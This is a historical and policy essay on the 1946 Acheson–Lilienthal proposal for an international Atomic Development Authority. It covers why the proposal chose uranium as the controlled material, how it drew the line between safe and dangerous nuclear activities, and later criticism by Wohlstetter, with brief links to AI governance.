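# The Atomic Development Authority of 1946 and the Line Between Safe and Dangerous Activities

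## The board's assignment and the physics it relied on

The Atomic Development Authority was an international body that five American consultants proposed in March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It would have owned the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make the explosive material for an atomic bomb, leaving the rest of atomic science and industry to individual countries, but it was never created. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the proposal. It is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after the official who commissioned it and the chairman of the group that wrote it. People who work on AI governance have recently returned to the episode. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the years around it for lessons about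 technologies that could bring great benefits but also enormous harm.

### The committee and the board

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The American delegate would need a position, so James F. Byrnes, the Secretary of State, appointed a committee on 7 January 1946 under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of American science during the war; Major General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb; and John J. McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. Byrnes had asked them only for a study of controls and safeguards. At their first meeting,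 on 14 January, they decided that safeguards made no sense without a plan, and that other governments would look to the Americans for one. They then gave the work to people who could do it full time.

David Lilienthal, who chaired this board of consultants, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency with dams and power stations across the American South. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, and Charles Thomas was a vice-president and the technical director of Monsanto, the chemical company. Harry Winne was vice-president in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. (The Atomic Archive's introduction to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* places him at General Motors, but Acheson's letter of transmittal lists General Electric.) The fifth member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory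 at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that developed the bomb.

The board first met on 23 January, and its members worked on little else for more than seven weeks. They toured Los Alamos and the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. They list no visit to Hanford, in Washington State, which had produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The historian Gregg Herken records in his *Notes for Chapter Nine* that the physicist Louis Slotin showed them round Los Alamos, three months before a radiation accident there killed him. They also spent days with industrial experts and geologists, and from 25 February they met almost continuously to argue and draft.

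In the introduction to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board's five members recall that they began far apart and rather gloomy, expecting to list alternatives with their strengths and weaknesses but recommend none. A month later they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. They credited close study of the facts, and thought that others who did the same study would probably reach the same conclusion. This was a hopeful view of governments, since the members had unlimited access to the American programme, which no foreign delegate would have, and they left some of what they had learned out of the published text for security reasons.

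Acheson's committee saw a first draft in early March and sent the board back to work twice. The final version, by Barnard and colleagues, is dated 16 March. Acheson forwarded it to Byrnes the next day, and the State Department published it on 28 March. In his foreword, Byrnes offered it as a basis for public discussion, not as American policy.

### Oppenheimer's part

Later writers tend to treat the plan as Oppenheimer's. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls him the board's "resident physics expert" and says the board followed his lead in putting the Authority at the centre. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, names him as the plan's primary author. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he led the consultants. Formally that is wrong, because Lilienthal was the chairman, but Oppenheimer may have led on the ideas.

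The report itself offers less evidence of who contributed what, because all five members signed it as unanimous and no passage carries one man's name. Barnard and colleagues wrote only that they had studied the principles of nuclear physics "with the help of the qualified members of our group". The plural probably includes Thomas, whom the Nuclear Museum describes as a plutonium chemist. But Oppenheimer was the only physicist among the five, so he very likely did most of the teaching. He had also worked on the policy earlier. The board's chapter on peaceful uses relies heavily on an unpublished study by a wartime panel of four scientists, including him. He went on explaining afterwards, with mixed results. Herken notes that one briefing left members of a congressional committee baffled, and sorry that there was no simpler way to safeguard the peace. The evidence therefore supports a leading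 technical role for Oppenheimer and a large share in the central idea, but it does not show that he wrote the report alone.

### From uranium to a bomb

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus of protons and neutrons, surrounded by electrons. Burning coal releases energy by rearranging electrons, while atomic energy comes from rearranging the nucleus, where the forces are far stronger. The number of protons determines the element, but atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons.

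When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and two or three neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, a chain reaction continues. The average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission is called *k*, so a single fission leads to *k*ⁿ fissions in the *n*th generation. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Reactor operators hold *k* at 1 to keep the output steady. In a bomb, *k* is well above 1. If *k* were 2, about eighty generations would split nearly all the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235 in roughly a millionth of a second.

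Uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction. Only fast neutrons can split it, and it slows or absorbs most of them before they do. Physicists now reserve "fissile" for isotopes that neutrons of any speed can split, chiefly uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium-239. The board used "fissionable", which today has a broader meaning that includes uranium-238.

One way to get bomb material, then, is to raise the share of uranium-235. This is enrichment, and it is laborious because the two isotopes are chemically all but identical and differ in weight by little more than 1%. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge pumped a gaseous uranium compound through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross very slightly faster. One pass achieves almost nothing, so the plant repeated it through thousands of stages. Uranium-235 is neither made nor lost on the way, which gives a simple formula for the yield:

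P = F × (f − t) / (p − t)

Here F is the weight of uranium fed in and P the weight of enriched product, while f, p and t are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the depleted remainder, or "tails". Ten tonnes of natural uranium (f = 0.7%), enriched to a product fit for weapons (p = 90%) with tails of 0.3% (t = 0.3%), yield about 45 kg of product, of which 40 kg is uranium-235. More than 99% of the original metal ends up as tails.

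The other way uses a reactor. A lump of natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction because uranium-238 absorbs too many of the neutrons. But slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones do, so the reaction will run if engineers space the uranium out in very pure graphite or heavy water, which slow the neutrons. Uranium-238 still captures some neutrons, and each nucleus that does so turns, after two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239, which is fissile and hardly exists in nature. Any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel makes plutonium, whatever its owners want it for. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate it with solvents and acids, without thousands of stages. This step, called reprocessing, is difficult because the used fuel is so radioactive that they have to work by remote control behind thick shielding.

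There are therefore two routes from the mine to a weapon. On the uranium route, a state mines ore, concentrates it, converts it to gas, enriches it to a high level and turns the product into metal parts. On the plutonium route, it mines and concentrates the same ore, makes fuel, burns the fuel in a reactor, reprocesses it and casts the plutonium. Thorium, another heavy metal, offers a variant of the second route. A reactor turns thorium into uranium-233, but the reactor needs uranium to start. A country that only wants electricity will still take many of the steps on one or both routes. It needs reactors, may well want enriched fuel for them, and may have reasons to recover the plutonium as new fuel.

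### How much material a weapon takes

The unit inspectors use today comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957 and checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful work. The agency's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of a material from which one cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For uranium, the agency mostly counts the uranium-235 in the material rather than the total weight, so the right-hand column below shows what the figure means in practice.

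| Material | Significant quantity | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | About 28 kg of uranium at 90% |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1,500 kg of uranium at 5%, or about 380 kg at 19.75% |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes of uranium | About 70 kg of uranium-235 |

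The agency warns against confusing these figures with critical masses, the smallest amounts that will sustain a chain reaction. The figures also allow for material a weapon-maker would lose in processing. The figure is 25 kg for highly enriched uranium, which can go into a weapon as it is. It rises to 75 kg for low-enriched uranium because that material must be enriched again, which will leave some of its uranium-235 in the tails. Both figures are round numbers set by convention. By the balance above, ten tonnes of natural uranium would yield 40 kg of uranium-235 in weapon-grade form, well over one significant quantity.

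### Why the board gave up on inspection alone

In 1945 most people who wanted to control the bomb had in mind a treaty banning it, enforced by inspectors. The board started from the same idea and dropped it. It wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that peaceful and military development are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", so an inspector in a national enrichment plant would spend his days watching lawful work that looked just like the unlawful kind. It cited an estimate, without showing the calculation, that a single diffusion plant in national hands would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on employees as well as gauges and account books. The board doubted that anyone good would take the job, and it expected people in any inspected country, Americans as much as anybody, to resent so many prying foreigners. It also thought that inspectors who did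 no research of their own would fall behind the operators and fail to recognise unfamiliar processes. But the board put most weight on rivalry between countries. If every country could lawfully make fissile material, each would fear that its neighbour was about to turn it into bombs, and that fear would be a reason to cheat. The board still considered inspection a vital part of any system, provided that something else first cut the task down to a manageable size.

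The board proposed a change of ownership. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that made fissile material, and in time take over research on atomic explosives. Nations and private firms would keep the work that could not lead to a bomb, under the Authority's licence and with fuel from its plants. Some of that fuel would be "denatured", which means mixed with another isotope to make it hard to use in a weapon. Inspectors could then look mainly for things that no country could legitimately possess, such as its own enrichment plant. The Authority would also develop atomic power and other peaceful uses, partly because the board thought a growing enterprise would attract abler people than a police force could. The handover would go in stages, starting with raw materials and ending with explosives, and the board left the United States government to decide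 when to stop making bombs. Knowledge would also be handed over in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed for the first negotiations might save a well-equipped country as much as a year in a five-year bomb programme, and accepted that risk.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto and abstained in the vote on 31 December 1946. According to the Department of Energy, the plan had failed by early 1947.

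## Choosing uranium as the material to control

Before the board could sort atomic work into safe and dangerous parts, it needed something physical to control. It chose uranium, and added thorium as a precaution. Every weapon had to depend on whatever the board chose, or a state could avoid the controls by building weapons without it. It also had to be rare or conspicuous enough for outsiders to track, which ruled out steel and electricity because every country uses them for so many purposes. People now apply the same test to computer chips when they look for a way to control AI.

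### The case for uranium

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board conceded that its job would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. It had reason to think this was impossible, based on nuclear physics. Very light nuclei release energy when they join, and very heavy ones release it when they split. Nuclei of medium weight, such as iron, release little energy either way. As far as the board knew, only reactions of very light or very heavy nuclei had ever released atomic energy on a large scale. It ruled out using light nuclei for the foreseeable future because nobody knew how to reproduce the conditions inside the sun.

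Physicists had split perhaps a dozen kinds of heavy nucleus, but uranium was the only substance found in nature in any quantity that could sustain a chain reaction. The board did not expect new discoveries to change that, since only the most highly charged nuclei split easily enough when a neutron hits them.

The board reasoned that perfect control of uranium would make thorium harmless, since nobody can make bomb material from thorium without uranium to start the reactor. It did not expect perfect control, so it wanted thorium controlled too, in case some uranium escaped. Some deposits contain both metals, which would make it easier to control them together.

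The rest of the argument was geological, and the board relied on outside experts and worded it more cautiously. Uranium and thorium are fairly abundant overall, and the board was sure that prospectors would find many new sources. But it was "apparently the view of the authorities" that rich ore forms only under very special conditions, so the areas to survey and control would be relatively limited. Industry also had little use for either metal at the time, so control would disturb little trade. Because rich ore occurs in far fewer places than oil, the board wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, countries competing for it could create intolerable tensions. This was another reason to put the mines under international control.

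The board wanted arrangements that had a reasonable chance of remaining effective for "the next decade or two" and could change after that. If another material became usable, adding it to a working system should be far easier than setting up the system.

The board planned no systematic or large-scale inspection of anything except raw materials, so a serious mistake about ore would have weakened the whole plan. Under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Authority would own or lease every useful deposit, run the mines and refineries, hold the stockpiles and sell by-products such as radium and vanadium. Its geologists would survey continuously. The board hoped they would need less access as they ruled out regions, but they would keep the right to return when knowledge changed. The Authority might leave a deposit unmined if its output would be too hard to audit.

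### Indispensable does not mean scarce

This argument combines the claim that a bomb needs uranium, which is a matter of physics, with the claim that rich deposits are few enough for one body to own and survey. The second claim depends on geology, prices and how hard people look.

Eighty years later, uranium is still essential to both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) compiles the standard statistics on uranium with the IAEA, and its *Uranium 2024* (2025) states that no form of fission power is possible without uranium. Every known nuclear weapon has used uranium or the plutonium that reactors make from it. Neptunium and americium might also work in weapons, but in practice reactors make those from uranium too.

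The claim that uranium was scarce looked weaker, even in 1946. Barnard and colleagues quoted the wartime scientific panel's study of peaceful uses, which saw no significant limit in the availability or cost of the basic materials, even for supplying heat and power on the scale of the whole world's consumption. This could be consistent with the board's geology, since a few places could hold a great deal of uranium. But a weapons programme needs far less uranium than a power industry does, and ore was a small part of the cost of a bomb, so a government could afford to mine deposits that no company would. Security therefore depended on how many countries had a little uranium they could use, whatever it cost, and the board said much less about that.

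### The wartime search for ore

The United States had been studying the same question in secret. *Uranium Exploration in the United States* lists three sources of the country's wartime uranium: the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, Great Bear Lake in Canada, and the Colorado Plateau, where it was a by-product of vanadium. Groves wanted to know about every other deposit in the world. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Grand Junction, CO*, his insistence led to the creation of the Union Mines Development Corporation. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) reports that the staff of the survey, code-named Murray Hill, went through tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries.

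The American and British governments were also buying uranium while the survey went on. In June 1944 they set up the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to acquire as much of the world's uranium and thorium as they could. That year it bought about 1,560 tonnes of uranium oxide from the Congo, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, and by 1947 Groves had put $37.5 million into a special account outside the usual audits. In 1945 Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to Shinkolobwe's output, and the Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union. The board would soon propose a treaty to secure for all countries roughly the control over these materials that the Trust was trying to buy for two.

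Six weeks before Acheson's committee first met, Groves, who would sit on it, summed up the results for the Secretary of War. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, put the Trust group's share of uranium output at 97%. He was counting only the output of countries that were already producing, though the museum repeats the figure as 97% of the world's ore. He placed 60% of the large, lower-grade deposits that companies could soon develop in South Africa, inside the British Empire, and 40% in Sweden, outside the group. By his estimate, the group had only 35% of the poor deposits that somebody might work in ten years or more if cost were no object, and Russia and Argentina had the rest.

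Groves thought Russian ore was far inferior and probably unobtainable unless the Soviet government disregarded cost completely. He considered new finds quite likely in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa, and wrote that there was "no possibility" of complete commercial and political control of the world's uranium and thorium. This is only a partial objection to the board's plan, because Groves was describing what two governments could buy, whereas the Authority would have had treaty rights in every country that joined.

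American geologists were finding that the size of the supply depended heavily on what counted as ore. The US Geological Survey (USGS) was at first interested in any material with more than 0.005% uranium or thorium, a grade at which a billion tonnes of rock holds 50,000 tonnes of metal. It soon realised that such material would run well into billions of tons, and it raised the threshold. Most of the material was hopeless commercially, but the rarity of rich ores did not mean that uranium itself was rare.

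### What prospectors found after 1946

According to Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters*, Soviet geologists had not found a single promising uranium deposit when Germany invaded in June 1941. After the war they searched the whole country. Tajikistan and Kazakhstan had good deposits, but these were so remote that the first ore came mostly from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Soviet Union was mining enough uranium for enrichment on an industrial scale, and it tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin's government had met the condition under which Groves said Russian ore would matter.

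The museum adds that nobody on the Allied side had a good idea of how much ore the Soviet Union was extracting. This suggests that mining in a closed country is hard to monitor from outside. The Authority's geologists would have had the right to enter, though, so the episode is weaker evidence of how well they would have done.

In the United States the shortage ended almost as quickly. The *Third Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1948) of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American atomic programme, still described a reliance on mostly foreign ore. Lilienthal was the commission's chairman. Two years after he had proposed international ownership of every uranium mine, he and his fellow commissioners wrote that competitive private industry, driven by profit, would develop new reserves best. In December 1949 the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, announced that the supply,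 once uncertain, was now assured. The New Zealand Press Association's *United States Overcomes Problem of Raw Materials for Its Atomic Projects* reports his explanation that the commission had learned to process the low-grade ores of the Colorado Plateau. According to Time magazine's summary, a congressional committee went further and found that the military could have as many bombs as it considered necessary, given several years' notice.

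Prospectors then found large deposits in Utah, New Mexico, Wyoming and Ontario during the boom of the 1950s. People already knew about some of the uranium. Time's *Uranium* describes the Happy Jack mine in Utah, which two men bought in 1946 for $1,000 as a copper property. They soon regretted it, because the copper contained so much uranium that nobody would process the ore. Within a few years, every pound of rock they dug was worth selling as uranium ore. The scarcity of 1946 was partly real, but people had also had little reason to look for uranium.

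### Resources and output today

The newest edition of the NEA and IAEA's survey, known as the Red Book, came out in September 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026), known resources recoverable for less than $260 a kilogram came to more than 8.1 million tonnes of uranium at the start of 2025. Mines produced 61,924 tonnes in 2024. The world's 418 operating reactors need slightly more, about 64,500 tonnes a year, according to Campbell (2026), in *IAEA reports uranium resources adequate to meet growing nuclear fuel demand*. In the Red Book's high scenario, demand more than doubles by 2050.

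The board's geologists were roughly right about commercial mining. Kazakhstan mined 39% of the world's uranium in 2024, Canada 24% and Namibia 12%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Uranium Mining Production*. Kazakhstan was in 1946 part of the Soviet Union, whose ore Groves had rated so poorly. Resources are also concentrated. Fifteen countries held about 95% of the uranium that miners could recover for under $130 a kilogram, according to the previous Red Book, the NEA and IAEA's *Uranium 2024* (2025). An international body could conceivably own the mines that supply most of the world's reactors.

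Small mines are harder to control, and so is uranium in mines dug for other minerals. The Olympic Dam deposit in Australia holds 17% of the world's identified uranium resources, and its owners mine the uranium together with copper. The board wanted any uranium mine outside the Authority to count as a violation in itself. But a copper or vanadium mine has a lawful reason to exist, so someone would have to check what its owners did with the uranium, which is the kind of inspection the board had hoped to avoid.

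### How small a loss would matter

Suppose that nations had kept their mines and an inspectorate had to make sure that none of the uranium went astray. The IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, so output in 2024 came to:

61,924 ÷ 10 ≈ 6,192 significant quantities

One significant quantity is about 0.016% of annual output, so inspectors would have to notice the loss of one tonne in every 6,200. If the mines' records consistently overstated or understated output by 1%, the error would be 619 tonnes a year, or about 62 significant quantities.

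The same calculation gives very different results for individual countries. The table uses the World Nuclear Association's 2024 figures for Kazakhstan and Namibia, and 2023 figures from the United Nations energy yearbook for India, Pakistan and Iran.

| Mines | Output (tonnes of uranium) | Significant quantities a year | One significant quantity as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2024 | 61,924 | 6,192 | 0.016% |
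| Kazakhstan, 2024 | 23,270 | 2,327 | 0.04% |
| Namibia, 2024 | 7,333 | 733 | 0.14% |
| India, 2023 | 485 | 48 | 2% |
| Pakistan, 2023 | 50 | 5 | 20% |
| Iran, 2023 | 21 | 2 | 48% |

Auditors could hardly fail to notice ten tonnes of uranium missing in Pakistan, though they would probably overlook the same amount in Kazakhstan. But Pakistan's mines produce a negligible share of the world's supply, and a year's output still amounts to five significant quantities.

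Ten tonnes of natural uranium is a long way from a bomb. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, but even that is only about 0.15% of what the world now mines in a year. The IAEA does not attempt this kind of audit. Its full accounting starts once the uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

International ownership would have removed part of the difficulty, because the Authority would have kept the records itself and had no national interest in falsifying them. It would still have had to find undeclared mines. At a grade of 0.1%, and with full recovery at the mill, ten tonnes of uranium would require 10,000 tonnes of ore, which a very small mine could supply.

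### The doubt about fusion

The board ignored the lightest elements because fusion, the joining of light nuclei, seemed out of reach. In the sun, temperatures of many millions of degrees keep the reaction going, and gravity holds the hot matter together. The board did not know how to duplicate these conditions and thought people might never learn. It wrote that "the maintenance of such reactions on earth" would not be possible in the foreseeable future.

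Six and a half years later the United States set off a fusion explosion. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972) follows the programme from President Truman's decision in January 1950, through new ideas from Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller at Los Alamos in early 1951, to the Mike test in November 1952. The board's sentence is still literally true, since it concerned keeping a reaction going and a bomb needs one only for an instant, but that reading seems too generous. Physicists at Los Alamos had studied a hydrogen bomb during the war, under Oppenheimer, and a reader of the published report would not have guessed that such a thing was under discussion. Secrecy may explain the omission. The board did admit elsewhere that it was "quite ignorant of the possibilities" in atomic weapons.

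After the hydrogen bomb, the amount of fissile material a state had no longer determined how much damage it could do. The Mike test device was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and its fusion fuel was deuterium, a form of hydrogen that can be extracted from ordinary water. No authority could own the world's water, and a diversion of uranium too small to worry about in 1946 could now lead to a far larger explosion.

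Controlling uranium still made sense after the invention of the hydrogen bomb, because every known hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to compress and heat its fusion fuel. A state without fissile material cannot set one off. Uranium also contributes much of the explosive energy. In the Mike test, about three-quarters of the energy came from fission, most of it in the natural uranium around the fusion fuel.

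Fusion reactors could eventually weaken the board's argument more than the hydrogen bomb did. A reactor that fused hydrogen isotopes would give off large numbers of neutrons, which its operators could use to turn thorium into uranium-233 without any uranium to start with. Thorium would then need control in its own right, not just as a precaution in case uranium leaked from the control system.

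## Sorting activities into safe and dangerous

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed to centralise only what security required and to keep the national and private field "as broad and diversified as possible", so it needed a rule for sorting safe activities from dangerous ones. The board decided against giving the Authority everything that used uranium because it thought a complete monopoly would be hard to live under. American industry would have had to change many of its practices for the worse. People would resent the restrictions and might stop supporting the security measures behind them, and some of the suspicion and deceit that the board expected from an inspection system would return. The board also wanted scientists and engineers outside the Authority to keep its staff in touch with new work and prevent "bureaucratic inbreeding".

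### The three-problem test

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists three problems that anyone who wants atomic weapons has to solve: getting the raw material, producing fissile material in suitable quality and quantity, and turning that material into weapons. It calls an activity dangerous if it offers a solution to any one of them, either as it stands or after "subtle alterations". By this test, a uranium mine is dangerous even though the ore is useless without further plants, and so is a weapons workshop, even if somebody else controls the fissile material it would need.

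An activity was safe if, with minimal supervision, it could not physically contribute to making weapons, whatever its operators intended. The board deliberately left intent out of both definitions, since it had rejected inspection partly because inspectors would have to guess at the purpose of lawful work. The wording about alterations meant that a reactor counted as dangerous if minor changes in its operation would let it make material for bombs, even if its owners were running it innocently.

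Applied strictly, the test would have classed almost any activity that used uranium-235 or plutonium as dangerous, so the board added two exemptions. One, based on quantity, covered amounts of material or rates of production that were small compared with what a weapon requires. The other, based on quality, covered denatured material.

An installation that met both conditions was safe, provided it did not make large quantities of suitable material. One that met only one condition might be safe with some supervision. Anything that used or made large amounts of material "not denatured, or not necessarily denatured" was dangerous. Under the last phrase, a plant that could make either denatured or undenatured material counted as dangerous, which put the burden of proof on the operator.

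The board then listed seven classes of activity. The right-hand column of the table applies its test to each.

| Activity | Side of the line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Safe | Solves none of the three problems |
| Small reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Small quantity and denatured |
| High-power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe, but "more marginal" | Denatured, with supervision |
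| Prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Raw material |
| Enrichment by any method then known | Dangerous | Fissile material |
| Reactors for making plutonium, and plants for extracting it | Dangerous | Fissile material |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Weapons |

### Five cases

A tracer laboratory is the easiest case to classify. Its staff buy tiny amounts of a radioactive isotope, put them into a patient, a plant or a machine, and track them by their radiation. Most of the isotopes used are not uranium or plutonium. The board saw no reason to limit this work for safety reasons, and expected it to progress very quickly.

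A small research reactor contains fissile material, so it can be classed as safe only under the exemptions. The board wanted such reactors to be widely available to supply neutrons for physics, chemistry and biology, and to make isotopes that decay too quickly to be shipped from a distant plant. Each reactor would use a small amount of denatured fuel. The board thought that even someone who collected the fuel from many of them would have no practical way to make a weapon.

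That leaves the proviso about making new material. The board said only that the power level should be low and gave no figure, but a textbook rule fills the gap. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day, which is the heat from one megawatt of power kept up for a day. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, or 8,000 grams, so for a reactor with a heat output of P megawatts:

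days to make one significant quantity ≈ 8,000 / P

| Heat output | Time at full power |
|---|---|
| 1 MW | 8,000 days, or about 22 years |
| 10 MW | 800 days, or a little over two years |
| 250 MW | 32 days |

The 250 MW figure is the design power of each wartime reactor at Hanford. A real reactor would take longer because it stops for repairs and refuelling. A reactor running on denatured uranium-235 would make less plutonium than the rule implies, since its fuel contains less uranium-238 per unit of heat.

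Nuclear Policy 101's lecture notes, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, say the board believed a small research reactor would need "a decade or more" to make enough plutonium for a bomb. The board gave no such number. It is about right for a reactor of 2 MW or less, but wrong for a 10 MW reactor, which scientists might also use purely for research. A treaty therefore could not have relied on the term "research reactor" and would have had to state a power limit.

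A large power reactor running on denatured fuel can meet the condition on quality, but it is hard to see how it could meet the condition on quantity. Of the seven classes, this was the only one that the board itself found doubtful.

An enrichment plant directly solves the problem of obtaining fissile material. It handles large amounts, and its product is not necessarily denatured, because the same equipment can enrich uranium slightly for reactors or highly for weapons. Raising natural uranium to 4% uranium-235 takes more than half the work of raising it to 90%, so the owner of a plant that makes only reactor fuel is closer to weapons material than the low percentage suggests. Under the board's test, what the owner has produced so far does not matter.

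The board classed uranium mining as dangerous, even though ore is about as far from a bomb as nuclear material can be. It judged activities by which problems they would solve for a state that wanted weapons, not by their distance from a weapon, and a state with its own ore can try to solve the other problems in secret.

Nuclear Policy 101 lists natural uranium among the "denatured" materials that the board considered safe. This does not fit the board's report very well. The board used "denatured" for treated uranium-235 and plutonium, and it wanted supervisors to keep natural uranium out of the power reactors it called safe.

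### Why power reactors were marginal

The power reactors the board had in mind would produce between 100 and 1,000 MW. The board argued that they would use up fissile material without making more, as long as they contained no additional uranium or thorium. Supervisors would therefore have to watch the design, construction and operation, and make sure that nobody replaced inert parts of the structure with either metal. Much depended on this supervision. If the power figures refer to heat, and if a converted reactor worked as well as one built for natural uranium, the largest would make 8 kg of plutonium in about eight days, though a converted reactor would probably take longer.

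The other danger was that a government might seize the fuel. To make weapons from it, the government would have to shut down the reactor, remove the intensely radioactive waste products from the fuel, separate the fissile material from the denaturant, and build weapons plants. The board called the separation "a fairly major technical undertaking" and thought the whole process would be conspicuous. It estimated that two or three years might pass before the fuel from one reactor became a small number of weapons. The board therefore judged these reactors safe because misuse would be slow and visible. This standard is weaker than requiring that a reactor be physically unable to contribute to weapons.

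The argument that the reactors would make nothing new also has a gap. The obvious way to denature uranium-235 is to mix it with uranium-238, but a reactor running on that mixture makes plutonium from the denaturant itself, even with no other uranium in the building. When the American utility Commonwealth Edison removed the first core of its Dresden-2 power reactor early in the 1970s, the fuel held about 450 kg of plutonium, more than fifty significant quantities, according to an essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009). Under the board's proviso, a reactor that makes this much plutonium is safe only if the plutonium is unsuitable for weapons. The board had assumed that plutonium could be denatured too, but twelve days after publication the State Department released a statement in which scientists from the Manhattan Project warned against relying on denaturing alone.

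The board liked power reactors despite these doubts because they would open much of the future industry to nations and private firms. It calculated that nations and firms could have about half of it, because each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous production reactor that had made the fuel. A natural-uranium reactor releases about one megawatt-day of heat in making a gram of plutonium, and splitting that gram in a safe reactor releases about the same amount again. The Authority would own the production reactors and could sell their power as a by-product.

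The one-to-one ratio holds only for fuel that comes from reactors. Most power reactors today run on slightly enriched uranium, and enrichment plants consume electricity rather than generate it, so the industry never divided into equal safe and dangerous halves. But these reactors still depend on a dangerous plant. The board already recognized this, writing that safe operations "are possible only because dangerous ones are being carried out concurrently". It also considered it fortunate that the Authority would have to stockpile denatured fuel before anybody could run a safe power reactor, since this left time to study how to supervise one.

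### Who may move the line

The board did not claim that its division was sharp or permanent. A new way of using denatured material in weapons, which the board thought unlikely but possible in principle, would move some activities to the dangerous side. The board wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the line "will not stay fixed", and that no agency deserved confidence unless it was qualified to keep re-examining the line. This was one reason the Authority was to do its own research.

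Someone would also need the power to change how activities were classified. The board wanted the charter to define the activities that were clearly dangerous and those that then seemed clearly safe. It expected difficulty with activities in between, and whenever new knowledge changed an activity's classification. Some changes might need the approval of individual nations, while others might need only that of a United Nations organ such as the Security Council, or the Authority might make them itself as an administrative matter. The board called these "close questions" in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* and left them to the negotiators.

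This was a large omission, because the two directions of change differ so much politically. Moving an activity to the safe side would give nations something new, and few would object. But if the Authority moved power reactors to the dangerous side, it would have to take over plants that nations had already built and relied on for electricity. A government facing that loss would have a strong reason to dispute the science. If each nation had to approve changes, activities could probably be moved only to the safe side. If the Authority could decide alone, governments would be giving an international staff the power to take over part of their electricity supply. The board's preference for classifying many activities as safe made the problem worse, because more of the doubtful ones would start out in national hands.

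### Wohlstetter's criticism and the replies

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, became the best-known critic of how governments later separated peaceful from military work. He argued in 1968, in RAND's *Perspective on Nuclear Energy*, that nobody could make a clean choice between a civilian atom and a military one. His 1976 essay "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules", which Zarate and Sokolski reprint, sets out much of his case. He and several colleagues returned to the subject in *Swords from Plowshares* (1979), which includes a chapter on keeping "dangerous" activities in check.

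Wohlstetter's main complaint was that a country could come very close to having a weapon without breaking any rule. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968 banned the weapons but let its members enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection. Governments worried about diversion, the secret removal of material from a civilian plant. Wohlstetter thought this distracted them from the stocks that countries could build up openly and use later. More signatures on the treaty or better inspectors would not help, because there would be no violation to find. He wanted governments to move the boundary of permitted activities to exclude any that could be misused with too little warning.

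He also showed how easily negotiators could draw the boundary in the wrong place. Many proposals of the time would have stopped countries without nuclear weapons from separating plutonium but still let them import it in fresh reactor fuel. Plutonium is much easier to extract from fresh fuel than from used fuel, which is dangerously radioactive. Early drafts of American agreements with Egypt and Israel had this flaw.

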